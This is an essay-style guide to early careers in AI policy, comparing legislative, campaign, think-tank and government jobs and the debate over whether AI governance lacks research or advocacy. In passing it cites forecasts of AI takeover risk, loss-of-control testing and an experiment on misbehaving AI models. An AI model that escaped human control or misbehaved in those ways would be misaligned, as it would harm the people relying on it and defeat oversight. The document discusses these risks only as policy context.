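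Legislative staff can miss this stage altogether. Serena Booth, a computer scientist, advised Democrats on the Senate banking committee before becoming a professor at Brown University. Her talk *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* begins with the difference between legislation and regulation. She says what she learned in that job now influences her research.

SB 53 gave several California agencies work of this kind. The Office of Emergency Services must set up one system for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and another for large developers to confidentially submit summaries of the risks from AI models they use internally. From January 2027, it must also send the legislature an anonymised, aggregate report on the incidents each year. The law exempts the original reports from public records requests, so officials who handle them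 will know things about AI accidents that think tanks can't look up. For somebody who wants to study such accidents, working there could be better than most research jobs.

A law that addresses the wrong problem will fail even if it is implemented well. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the major opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the larger threat. 80,000 Hours uses this example to argue for having thoughtful people in government, but the example supports research training about equally well, since someone had to notice that the problem had changed.

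In the United States, an agency post is the weakest first job of the three government options, even according to people who favour government work. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job to gain influence on AI policy, because promotion to a senior post usually takes so long. It makes exceptions for people who already have relevant experience from elsewhere or are fairly senior civil servants.

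That advice doesn't transfer well to Britain, because government departments develop most of the bills that become law, and specialist government lawyers draft them on the departments' instructions. A junior civil servant on the team for an AI bill could see more of the drafting than a researcher in an MP's office would. In Brussels, European Commission staff write the first draft of a law, while parliamentary assistants are closer to the amendments and to the closed negotiations that usually settle the final text.

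### Campaigns

80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* describes campaigns as the easiest way in. They require no particular credentials, a volunteer can start within weeks, and their small staffs give responsibility quickly to anyone who proves reliable. Campaign work teaches people to persuade those who don't already agree. According to the guide, a good strategist works out what an undecided voter would find compelling, while many politically engaged people, when asked what a candidate should say, answer with whatever appeals to them.

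Tom Smith talked to voters on the street in the spring of 2026 as a volunteer for Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Smith had expected to need detailed knowledge of Bores's policies, but he learned that most voters asked the same few basic questions or just wanted to see that an enthusiastic young person supported the candidate.

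He estimated that a good canvasser gained about a third of a vote an hour and a weaker one about a tenth, and that 250 votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. A good canvasser would need 750 hours to gain that many votes. These are rough guesses by a committed supporter, though he had already lowered the hourly figures from the canvassers' own estimates, which were closer to one vote an hour.

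For a newcomer learning policy work, the quick feedback from campaigning matters more than the votes it wins. One of Smith's friends met a man at a farmers' market who opposed Bores because he thought the RAISE Act was burdensome regulation. The friend explained how little the law required, and guessed that the man's chance of voting for Bores had gone from 5 percent to 30 percent. The guess may be generous, but the friend could see within minutes whether the explanation worked, while someone who writes a think tank report on the same law might never learn whether it persuaded anyone.

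Smith says the campaign had very few paid employees, many of them just out of college, and he believed its best canvassing organisers earned $30 an hour. They scheduled shifts and did administrative work late into the night, which teaches management and some politics but hardly any AI policy.

A campaign job can lead to a staff job if the candidate wins. Bores lost the June primary, finishing second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman who had co-sponsored the same AI law, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Bores said his opponents in the AI industry had spent more than $10 million against him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, the industry-backed group that opposed him, had raised over $100 million and got involved in nearly 30 races. A 23-year-old organiser can't control spending on that scale, so it would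 be a mistake to choose a campaign only for the congressional job that might follow.

Lasher, who won, had himself been an aide to a politician, Mayor Michael Bloomberg. The people who worked for Bores still have useful experience and contacts, and other campaigns may hire them. Campaign jobs are harder to find now that the midterms are over. Newly elected members are hiring staff for January 2027, but until the 2028 contests begin, newcomers who want campaign work will have to look for local races or for states such as Virginia that elect legislators in odd years.

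### Three years in Congress or three at a think tank

In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours wrote that three years as a congressional staffer often signals deeper and more applied know-how than three years at a think tank. 80,000 Hours presents this as a judgment and offers no data. The claim is partly about what an employer will assume, as the word "signals" indicates.

Entry-level jobs are scarce and turnover in them is quick, so an employer could reasonably assume that someone who has stayed three years has probably earned a promotion or two. That record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of what the average beginner will learn, since many who started at the same time will have left.

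The advantage also depends on the next employer. A committee or lobbying firm would want someone who has negotiated an amendment, but a research organisation would want to read something the applicant wrote. That is harder for congressional staff to provide because they rarely sign their work.

The guide also claims that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. That looks achievable in the House, where a staff assistant often takes about that long to become a legislative assistant who manages a set of issues. Promotion tends to be slower in the Senate, and someone who spends months looking for a first paid job will need longer in either chamber. Unlike most think tanks, Congress requires few formal credentials, even at later career stages. For a graduate who doesn't want to go back to university, this is probably the best reason to choose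 Congress.

Much of the first year is office work, so it is unclear how much a newcomer learns from it. 80,000 Hours says that even an intern gains contacts, a credential and a sense of how the place works, which may advance a career more than an AI job without them. This is plausible for an office that lets juniors sit in on meetings or help write bills. Other offices are strictly hierarchical, and a newcomer there could spend a year near important decisions without seeing how they are made. Newcomers can find out which kind an office is by asking people who have worked there.

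### Burnout and mistakes that last

80,000 Hours warns that government work is unusually likely to cause burnout. Staff work long hours with little job security, and high turnover means they must keep building relationships with new colleagues and bosses. A congressional aide can lose their job because their boss loses an election. Campaign workers often have to move for jobs that pay poorly.

None of the 80,000 Hours guides says how many people burn out, and the cheerful first-hand accounts can't show it either. Nickelson "absolutely loved" her year, but she was writing for the website of the organisation that had placed her, where unhappy fellows are unlikely to publish. She does describe some relief when Congress is in recess, as meetings stop, people wear jeans, and staff catch up on longer projects.

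The risk of doing harm is a more serious objection, because other people would be harmed. As 80,000 Hours puts it, reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report. It says a well-meaning person could make things worse, for example, by tying AI safety to one political camp, leading the public to think the risks are under control when they aren't, or holding back technology that would have done a lot of good.

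Critics of SB 53 make roughly the second complaint, arguing that it appears to protect whistleblowers but leaves out most of the people who might need protection. Its supporters can answer that California had no such law before, and that companies now have to publish their safety plans. The whistleblower clause has proved hard to revisit. Six weeks after the signing, Wiener told reporters he had no plans to update the law.

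A junior aide can seldom cause this kind of harm alone, because senior staff and the legislature's lawyers normally check drafts. Those checks are probably weakest in the last days of a session, when the text changes fastest and, as with SB 53, even the sponsor may not remember afterwards what went in. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions with a large downside, get training first and take on projects that match their abilities. A newcomer to a legislature can follow this advice by looking for a boss who has already taken a bill through and will read every line the newcomer drafts.

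## The case for alternating, and how mentors order the steps

Many people with long policy careers would tell a graduate not to agonise over the choice, because they expect her to do both kinds of work. In the summer of 2021, about a dozen American policy professionals gave career talks that drew more than 500 sign-ups. One speaker didn't see think tank work as a career in its own right. People in policy usually switch between thinking about policy and carrying it out, and they often leave government because they burn out or a new administration replaces them. Other advice was to consider spending a few years in government, then doing something else, then perhaps returning, since carrying lessons from one place to another benefits both the person and society.

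The advice came with seven examples of real careers, which illustrate the move from research into government much better than the move back. Five people began in research, at a think tank, university or nonprofit. Four of them went next into Congress or the executive branch, and the fifth became a journalist. The other two began in Congress. One became a lobbyist, and the other went to the executive branch and then back to Congress. None of the seven moved from government into a research job, though some of the careers were only a few years old, so that move may have come later.

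Brundage also encourages most people to get experience in several sectors and to make the most of whichever one they are in. People in government and industry see decisions as they happen, but have less say over what they work on and find it harder to publish. People in universities and civil society can publish freely and look more impartial, but know less about the newest AI systems and about what governments are likely to do. But he thinks someone who cares a great deal about the freedom to publish may belong in a university for life, and that activists may belong in civil society.

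The 2022 chip controls fit the case for alternating better than the case for research first, since Matheny and Chhabra went from government to research and back.

Moving around has drawbacks, though. A federal rule can take years to draft, revise and defend in court, so an official who leaves after two years may never find out whether her rule worked. Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technologists in government, warns that newcomers can spend two years in Washington responding to whatever comes in and leave without having changed anything. Writing in *Launchpad*, a newsletter the institute started in May 2026, he asks them to decide early what they want to be different two years later.

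### The steps and the reasons for them

Following the speakers' combined advice, an American with a new bachelor's degree would spend a year or two working in Congress or at a Washington think tank, earn a policy master's or a law degree, and then use a fellowship to get into government. If she started at 22 and spent two years in the first job, two on a master's and one on a fellowship, she would finish at 27, or at 28 with a three-year law degree.

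The first job comes before the degree because degrees are expensive and people often choose the wrong one. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, which draws on conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals, recommends that most people work for one to three years first. Working helps them find out whether they like policy and which degree would help, and it makes them stronger applicants. Many graduates go straight into a master's because it is the easiest option.

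The speakers mostly treated Congress and think tanks as interchangeable first jobs in this sequence. One congressional staffer favoured Congress for its contacts, its range of subjects and the government jobs it leads to. Another professional advised getting started somehow, even in a job with little impact, because the contacts from the first job lead to the second.

A think tank post can also lead to a job in Congress. In Roll Call's 2015 advice column *The Revolving Doors of D.C.’s Think Tanks*, a student with an internship at a think tank close to one of the parties asked how to move to a congressional office. The columnist guessed that the think tank might have an established system, in which an assistant worked on one subject for a year or two and then got a recommendation for a junior legislative job, without having to start at the front desk. But the columnist added that many congressional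 offices promote their own staff.

Research internships at think tanks are hard to get. Staniland (2026), in *Entering the foreign policy community in 2026*, quotes a warning that hundreds of people apply to the well-known ones in every cycle, so newcomers shouldn't expect to start there. One contributor had spent hundreds of hours as an undergraduate organising a conference with National Taiwan University, and got a first think tank internship partly because of a guest speaker there.

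The degree comes second because senior jobs tend to require one. A speaker with experience in Congress guessed that about 60 percent of senior staff in members' offices had an advanced degree, and about 80 percent on committees. Degrees matter even more at think tanks and in the executive branch. Graduate school also gives people time to learn a subject before they take a job that leaves no time for it, which was Kissinger's worry.

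Advisers prefer universities in Washington because students there can work or intern during term. Jordan Schneider, who runs a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, writes in his career guide, ChinaTalk's *Policy*, that this is "the dominant strategy" for getting a Washington policy job but guarantees nothing. Graduates may have to intern for a long time at $15 to $20 an hour, without health insurance, before they find a full-time job, and the route does little to make their thinking stand out.

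The speakers wanted people to finish their degrees before joining the executive branch so that they wouldn't start too junior. On the federal pay scale, a bachelor's degree usually qualifies someone for grade 5 or 7, a master's for grade 9 and a doctorate for grade 11. But a graduate who joined at grade 7, in a post with regular promotions, could reach grade 9 after one year and grade 11 after two. She would then outrank a classmate who had spent those two years on a master's and started at grade 9. The degree helps more later, when people compete for senior posts, or when someone's first post doesn't offer regular promotions.

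80,000 Hours is wary of low-level civil service jobs as a first step because advancement is slow. A fellowship avoids part of that delay by putting people with advanced degrees straight into policy work. But applicants should check that a recommended programme still exists. 80,000 Hours still lists the Presidential Management Fellowship, for years a standard way into federal agencies for people with new graduate degrees, but President Trump ordered its closure in February 2025.

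### Where advisers disagree or have changed their minds

The sharpest disagreement is about doctorates. An American PhD often takes five or six years, so someone who began at 24 would finish at about 30. The 2021 speakers thought a shorter degree followed by several years of policy work was often better. They made exceptions for people who want to be professors, some of whom rotate between a university and government, and for people who hope to run research programmes at agencies such as DARPA, which funds research for the military. One speaker with a PhD said the degree can get people into government at a higher level, though perhaps no higher than they would have reached by working during those years. British doctorates are shorter, about three years by the speakers' estimate, because students skip the initial coursework.

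Even the research agencies do not require a doctorate. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, most of their programme managers have one, but some have only a bachelor's or associate's degree.

80,000 Hours has shifted its emphasis away from long training. Its guide to master's degrees repeats its earlier warning that untrained people can do harm when they go straight into hard global problems, and that a PhD reduces this risk. *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, which it published in February 2026, tells readers to avoid paths with slow prerequisites such as PhDs, especially if they expect the main decisions about AI within a few years. A student could follow both pieces of advice by choosing quicker training, but one who read only the first would make a very different plan from one who read only the second.

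Zwetsloot thinks academics in particular wait too long to apply for policy jobs. They want to understand their subject a little better first, but from outside government they can't tell which gaps in their knowledge matter. In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *You’re probably underestimating what you can contribute*, he cites a colleague's view that a congressional staffer's job is to "mobilize expertise", not to be the expert. Horizon exists to recruit such people, so it has an interest in telling them they are ready.

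People disagree less about law degrees. Lawyers are trained to see how a bill's wording will affect the way an agency carries it out, which is valuable in Congress. But one law student who wanted to write legislation found that the first year focused on litigation, and the speakers advised against law school for anyone set on think tank research.

Advisers also disagree about when to specialise. 80,000 Hours recommends building general career capital first, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help in the next job, because most entry-level policy jobs don't focus on AI. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that he would give the same advice in most fields but not in AI. He said so many questions about AI have had no serious attention that a young person who studies one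 in depth can quickly become one of the top experts on it. Much of this disagreement is due to differences between jobs, because a legislative correspondent has to answer letters on any subject, while a researcher can often pick one and stay with it.

Chilson thinks credentials matter less than they used to in public debate, where anyone can publish. Once the debate turns into policy, he says, credentials and experience still help people gain access, though perhaps a little less than before.

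Brundage now calls his earlier career guide basically obsolete because the field has changed so much. OpenAI didn't exist when he started, and governments had far fewer AI policy jobs until recently. He therefore advises against planning for a specific dream job, because it probably won't be open at the right time.

### Four careers

Todd Moss went from research to government and back. He worked at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank where the standard product was a paper full of regression tables. In 2007, at 37, he became a deputy assistant secretary of state for African affairs. He told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that he never saw a regression table in that job. He got a steady stream of summaries, usually a page or less, with the minimum he needed to make a decision.

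Moss says working in government taught him how little time officials have to read, and how much of their work is getting their own colleagues to agree. On his first day, his boss grabbed his forearm and told him that the enemy was "right here in the building". When he returned to the think tank, he stopped running cross-country regressions. He and a colleague, Ben Leo, helped design what became the US International Development Finance Corporation, which Congress created in 2018. When they first pitched it to Bob Corker, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he stood up and called it a terrible idea. They answered his objections, and by the third conversation Corker's aide was suggesting improvements. Moss now spends most of his policy work writing private memos of one or two pages, each for a particular official.

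Moss's research training is still useful in his current job, which is translating other people's analysis for officials. Somebody who had never run a regression would have trouble knowing which analysis to translate.

Chilson went from government to research. He was a software engineer before law school, and during the first Trump administration he was chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He says his combination of engineering and legal training opened doors because it was rare. He thinks engineers new to policy often expect a law to run like code, when the official who enforces it, the judge who reviews it and the company that has to comply may all read it differently. He believes people learn this mainly through experience, including losing a few debates. Not all of his own lessons came from his jobs, though. He traces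 his doubts about regulation to a popular book on chaos theory that he read as a teenager.

Brundage worked at the US Department of Energy before doing research at Arizona State University and Oxford. He joined OpenAI in 2018 and left in October 2024. He says all of these jobs inform his advice and probably bias it, but he doesn't credit particular skills to particular jobs. He thinks working inside a company or a government makes it easier to see when a decision is coming, which helps people publish in time to influence it.

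The weakest claim for any step comes from a British civil servant who, in an online discussion, *What type of Master’s is best for AI policy work*, describes studying public policy at King's College London, writing a dissertation on AI policy and then joining the civil service. Asked by another participant whether the degree had made the job possible, the civil servant said it hadn't, but that it had probably raised their pay grade by one. This was partly because of experience gained during the degree and partly because studying had left time to apply for jobs instead of taking the first one offered. One anonymous case can't show how British careers usually go, but it fits a system that recruits graduates openly and doesn't expect them to have a master's.

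All four of these people reached their goals or came close, so their careers are weak evidence for the same reason as the figures on think tank staff who won senior appointments. People who moved around and got stuck, or left for better pay, rarely give interviews about it. In a related warning on ChinaTalk, Schneider says that nearly everyone, himself included, will tell newcomers to do what they did or, if they are miserable, not to do it.

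### How a mentor might advise two people

Suppose a mentor in Washington meets two people in December 2026 who want to help set up a federal system for reporting AI accidents. One is 24 and has spent a year writing a good blog on AI accidents, but she has never watched anyone turn a proposal into law. The other is 29 and has spent five years handling technology policy for a congressman, and the longest thing he has written is a two-page memo.

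The mentor begins with the writer's best post, which proposes that developers report serious accidents to a new office in the Commerce Department. He asks which committee would take the bill and what its chair would want. He also asks which companies would object, what they would accept instead, and what the office would stop doing if it got half the money. She knows a lot about the accidents but can't answer the question about the committee. He then asks what her dream job would be in ten years, a question Moss puts to job applicants. She would like to run the office she has proposed.

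He recommends a junior job in a legislature, preferably as a legislative correspondent in an office that works on technology. New members of Congress are hiring for January, so she should apply now. She should also apply to state legislatures. The blog won't be enough for these applications, so she should also write a strong letter to a constituent. The Horizon Institute for Public Service advises people aiming for Congress that such a letter is more useful than a ten-page research paper.

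In the meantime, she should cut her post to one page, show it to three current or former staffers and ask each what would make it fail, then revise it and go back to them, as Moss did with Corker. She could also upload a draft bill to a website that Chilson's institute built, which uses AI to work out how people such as an ambitious attorney general or a profit-minded executive might abuse the law.

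They agree in advance on what would change the plan. If she has drafted only letters after a year, despite asking for more substantial work, she should look for another office before she gives up on government. If she has seen bargaining firsthand and dreads it, but still spends her weekends writing about accidents, she should apply for research posts. She can put off the master's until she knows which of these is true.

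The mentor asks the staffer for an opinion and then challenges it. The staffer says the reporting office would be cheap to run, so the mentor asks how many reports it would receive. The staffer guesses 200 a year. If each one takes an analyst two days to assess, that makes 400 working days, or about two full-time staff. But the number of reports depends on how the law defines an accident. If a looser definition brought in 2,000 reports, the office would need about 18 analysts. The staffer knows which definition the companies would accept, but not how many reports it would produce or how to find out.

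The mentor suggests a year or two in a research post under someone who reads drafts closely. If no such post is available, an evening master's with a good statistics course would be the next best option. A PhD would take far too long to fix this problem.

First, though, he should spend three months on a 15-page paper estimating how many reports a federal scheme would receive, using the record of similar schemes in aviation and cybersecurity. Shaikh says recommendations should identify who could carry them out, estimate the money and staff required, and acknowledge the political constraints. The staffer will find the last part easy. Shaikh also advises researchers to ask for criticism throughout a project, because many of them resist large changes once they have a finished draft. So he should show three critical readers his outline before he writes the paper.

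The mentor will watch how he takes the criticism. If he goes back to the evidence and changes his estimate, research is probably worth pursuing. If he looks for wording that will satisfy each critic, he is still treating the work as a negotiation, and he needs closer supervision than a busy think tank may give him. If he has two pages by March and keeps offering to help his old colleagues count votes, he should apply for a committee job.

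These two could work together, since each has what the other lacks, and good teams often form that way. But neither can yet tell when the other is wrong. Brundage observes that people who have none of a technical skill usually gain a lot from learning the basics and less from each further step. The same is probably true here, so the writer can learn some procedure and the staffer some statistics without mastering either.

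### Jobs and courses that combine the two

A part-time degree is the easiest way for a newcomer to combine study with work. Many Washington master's programmes hold classes in the evening and keep workloads light enough for students to have a job, and many of their teachers work in policy by day. This suits a think tank assistant with regular hours, but a congressional aide would find it much harder while Congress is in session.

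Secondments, in which one employer lends an employee to another, mostly suit people who are already established. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US agency can borrow someone from a university, a state government or certain nonprofits for up to two years, extendable by up to two more. The European Commission takes national officials as seconded experts, usually with at least three years' experience. Beginners in research have an option in Britain, where the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes doctoral students for about three months, typically to write a briefing for MPs and peers. The US government also lends staff to think tanks, with federal officials going to the Brookings Institution and military officers to CSIS.

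Some research jobs involve frequent contact with government. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service answer questions from members and their staff, so they quickly learn what Congress wants to know. RAND does research for federal agencies under contract. According to 80,000 Hours, many people who spend most of their careers in government work for such contractors for a time, sometimes early on to gain experience and sometimes while their party is out of power.

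Think tanks differ in how much of this contact reaches junior staff. Schneider (2026), in *The Think Tank New Breed (IFP + FAI)*, interviewed the heads of the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, two Washington think tanks that want whoever writes a policy brief to pitch it to Congress. A researcher there would hear a staffer's objections first-hand. At a think tank with a separate outreach team, she might get them weeks later in a colleague's summary, or never.

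For a newcomer who can't decide between research and government, a job like this is probably the best compromise, provided that junior staff get to meet officials. Some think tanks send only their senior fellows, and not the assistants who did the research. An applicant can ask when a research assistant last briefed a congressional office and what changed in the paper afterwards.

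## Whether AI governance lacks ideas or people to carry them out

Advice about first jobs often depends on what the adviser thinks the field lacks. Another junior researcher may add little if AI governance has plenty of good proposals but few people to get them adopted, while another advocate (someone whose main job is to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy) will have little worth promoting if the proposals are vague. People in the field were arguing about this by 2023, and in 2025 one of them counted the staff working in research and in advocacy.

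### Counting researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, then director of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, counted the people working on AI governance at American organisations. He used the organisations' public websites, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what the rest of their organisation did. Counting part-timers as fractions of a person, he found 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to 1.

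Green-Lowe was sure he had put some people in the wrong group and missed others, but he was confident that his method would give a true ratio between 3 and 4. He kept the list of names semi-private because many of these organisations prefer a low profile, so most readers can't check his classifications.

He left out technical safety researchers, recruiters and fundraisers, full-time students, professors with no tie to a policy group, and anyone who opposed active regulation. He also left out the ten people at his own organisation and the 22 at Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI capabilities. Researchers would still outnumber advocates by about 3.1 to 1 if his own ten were counted as advocates, and by about 4 to 1 if Epoch's staff were counted as researchers. Three British organisations whose work he thought relevant to the United States had another 64 researchers.

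For a newcomer, the most important exclusion is government staff, whom Green-Lowe omitted because they aren't supposed to promote particular policies. Legislative correspondents and export control officials are therefore in neither group, and most people who followed the advice to start in government wouldn't be either.

He also had a stake in the result. Most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his organisation, he expected its staff would soon need other jobs, and he was arguing that donors should move money from research to advocacy.

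### Steps away from a decision

Green-Lowe thinks that AI companies have strong incentives to release systems before testing them properly, and that only laws or similar pressure will change this. He ranks work by how many steps it is from creating that pressure. Legislators, regulators and judges are at zero. An advocate who lobbies them is one step away, and someone who drafts a bill for the advocate to promote is two. A paper that comments on another person's proposal, or suggests a new idea for somebody else to draft, is three steps away, and a general survey of AI's risks is four.

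Working out where to set the computing threshold for an AI licence would be three steps away on this scale, because it changes nothing unless somebody drafts a licensing bill, an advocate promotes it and a politician with enough power takes it up.

He compares the field to a building site. With 1,000 builders, it makes sense to employ a full-time surveyor, who makes all of them more productive. With only two, it would be better for the surveyor to help build. He would put perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the field on drafting and most of the rest on advocacy.

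Many researchers would reply that they brief officials too. Green-Lowe allows for this by supposing that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. That adds the equivalent of ten full-time advocates and subtracts the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers, which leaves about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one.

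His best evidence comes from his own meetings in Congress, where he found gaps in knowledge that could be filled without new research. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

Policy work differs from a building site in one respect, because people in policy change jobs. The CSET researchers who wrote about chip controls were two or three steps from decisions about them until some of the researchers moved to the White House and helped make those decisions.

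Green-Lowe's argument also depends on advocates asking for the right laws. He thinks the field already knows enough for this, and he estimates that the policies his organisation promoted would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He compares this with a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1 percent is an assumption. He wants fewer people to study questions such as whether a particular bill would reduce the danger by that much, or at all.

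### The argument for political will

In July 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a similar case from Europe in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He takes the American staff ratio from Green-Lowe, so his post isn't independent evidence for it.

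He defines political will as how far policymakers have moved through four stages: knowing that serious people are worried about AI, becoming convinced themselves, pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when that requires a sacrifice. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums hadn't reached the first stage. Forty members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had spoken publicly about human-level AI or about people losing control of AI systems. He counted roughly three at the last stage.

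One reason he gives is that industry meets with officials far more often than civil society or academics do. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

Segerie also argues that known safety measures go unused. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices found across the industry would have scored 59 percent. Segerie reads the low scores as a failure to apply what people already know, and that is a fair explanation of the difference between 35 and 59. Getting from 59 to 100 would take measures that no company had adopted, and the scores don't show whether anyone had worked them out.

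Segerie revised some of his other evidence after readers challenged it. He had searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter used an AI model to read them all for meaning and found that 108, about 7 percent, raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie agreed that his search had been too narrow and reviewed 64 submissions flagged for related concerns. He found about nine that discussed human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Explicit talk of extinction was rare, but concern about losing control was much more common than he had first suggested.

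Segerie had also cited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent with today's level of effort and 7 percent under a strictly enforced international agreement. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a considerably smaller reduction, and Segerie changed the 7 percent to 19 percent. These figures are weak evidence for putting people into advocacy instead of research, because they are one forecaster's guesses and part of the reduction comes from the time an agreement would give technical researchers.

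Another commenter doubted that existing best practices would be enough. Segerie answered that he wasn't claiming the practices would make a superhuman AI safe, and that outside testing and incident reporting would show whether they were working. This is a good reason to adopt the measures now, though someone would still have to design the tests and interpret the results.

A different objection draws on the economist Milton Friedman's view that governments in a crisis adopt whatever ideas are already available. If so, researchers should prepare plans and wait. Segerie partly agrees, but thinks officials will pick the plans whose supporters they already know and trust. The chip controls fit both views, since the plans were ready in advance and some of the people who wrote them were in government by then.

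A professional advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying defended research on how different audiences react to a message. Companies had given him large amounts of this data, and he thought similar studies would make each hour of AI advocacy more effective. Segerie agrees, and would also like more work on turning political support into specific requirements for companies. He uses one experiment on misbehaving AI models in most of his presentations to officials. An advocate without such evidence would probably have a harder time persuading them.

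### How concrete a proposal has to be

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, took the opposite view in 2023. Replying to someone who thought a lack of public support was holding AI governance back, he said the field mainly lacked good concrete proposals. He expected support to grow anyway as companies released more powerful systems.

Akash Wasil, who joined the discussion, thought both were scarce but was more excited about building support. He considered some proposals ready to promote, including a federal AI agency modelled on the ones that regulate drugs and aviation, and licences for the most advanced models.

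They disagreed mainly about how much detail a proposal needs before anyone can campaign for it. Ngo thought that "make companies pass safety tests" wasn't enough, because somebody has to say which tests. As evidence, he said that the surge of interest in AI that spring had given the field a great deal of political attention without its having to work for it, and the best it could do was call for a six-month pause, which he considered deeply flawed. Wasil replied that the people involved had also lacked relationships with those who mattered. He thought agencies could settle a lot of the detail after politicians had decided to act, and that experienced policy people would help improve the proposals once they were interested.

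California's SB 53 suffered from a shortage of both ideas and people to carry them out. Its casualty threshold seems arbitrary, which suggests that leaving details until late causes problems, even though Wasil is right that agencies fill them in. More analysis might have helped with the threshold, but it wouldn't have saved the bill's protection for contractors, which was dropped in negotiations.

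Ngo expected public support to come more or less by default, and that forecast has held up fairly well, but new laws have not followed automatically. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) reported that in a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. However, people can easily agree with a pollster about an issue they don't consider a priority. Segerie notes that only about 1 percent of Americans named AI when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem. He also says that polls had shown majority support for regulation for some time without the White House doing much about it.

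The supply of proposals has also changed since 2023. Congress is now considering bills on frontier AI, including one from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would require pre-release tests for loss of control. Ngo's complaint was stronger when a pause was the best-known idea.

In an essay that Segerie discusses, Ngo has since argued that raising awareness without concrete proposals can backfire, for example by prompting people to start new AI companies. Segerie partly accepts this but answers that advocates now have specific things to ask for, such as enforcement of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

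### What employers can't find

Employers' answers don't clearly support either view. In the 2023 hiring interviews that produced the list of research skills described earlier, every organisation Sam Clarke spoke to wanted people for policy development. Demand was high because policy windows, short periods when an issue has attention and change is possible, had begun to open more often.

This work requires judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and working out what a particular official or company would have to do to put it into practice. Few people could do it because these two abilities seldom go together. Someone who judges policies well but can't work out the practical steps writes the kind of paper Green-Lowe complains about. Someone who can work out those steps but lacks that judgment could push through a law that makes things worse.

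Clarke's interviews are limited evidence, because organisations that produce proposals will want people who can write them. Even so, some of the think tanks and AI companies he spoke to also wanted staff to build consensus and deal with the people a policy would affect.

Good evidence since then is hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of material on hiring, still rated Clarke's study the most comprehensive public source on governance jobs. Its author was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. Some newer, unpublished data pointed to a need for people with both technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

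The review also identified 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work, and gave a rough guess that the number finishing each year was in the mid-hundreds. Green-Lowe counted about 258 researchers and advocates in the whole United States. The fellowships aren't all American and many fellows will go elsewhere, but the field doesn't seem to lack beginners. Still, at least a few of the programmes took fewer people than they had room for, possibly because too few applicants met their standard.

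Late in 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. For governance, the interviewees most wanted people who knew policy and had direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch or how officials made policy in practice. The interviewees thought that people learned much of this only on the job, and that a placement in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank was far more useful than a policy project done alone.

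Of all the hiring evidence, Teichman's study gives the most support to starting in government, but it describes what one group of applicants lacks and doesn't show that government experience is scarce everywhere. Organisations that hire through research fellowships meet many people who can analyse an AI system but have never worked for a legislator. A manager recruiting from congressional offices might instead complain that candidates know the committees but can't read a technical paper.

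Seniority may matter more than either kind of background. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* drew on conversations with managers in technical research, policy and communications. These managers struggled to find people with a strong track record who cared about AI risk and could lead work without much supervision. BlueDot adds that a few impressive projects can count as a track record in place of years of employment. Brundage had noticed a similar shortage of independent senior researchers in 2024. A field could have too many junior researchers and too few senior ones, which a ratio of researchers to advocates would not show.

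### What one more advocate is worth

An illustrative formula shows how much we can conclude from the staff count. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose that the field's results equal A^a × R^(1−a), where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how much results depend on advocacy. If a is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in advocates helps as much as a 1 percent increase in researchers. If a is 0.2, the increase in researchers helps four times as much as the same increase in advocates.

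One extra advocate raises results by about a/A of their current level, and one extra researcher by about (1−a)/R. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of an advocate relative to a researcher:

(a / (1−a)) × (R / A)

Because there are fewer advocates than researchers, adding one advocate increases their number by about 1.8 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent for a researcher. Whether that makes the advocate more valuable depends on a.

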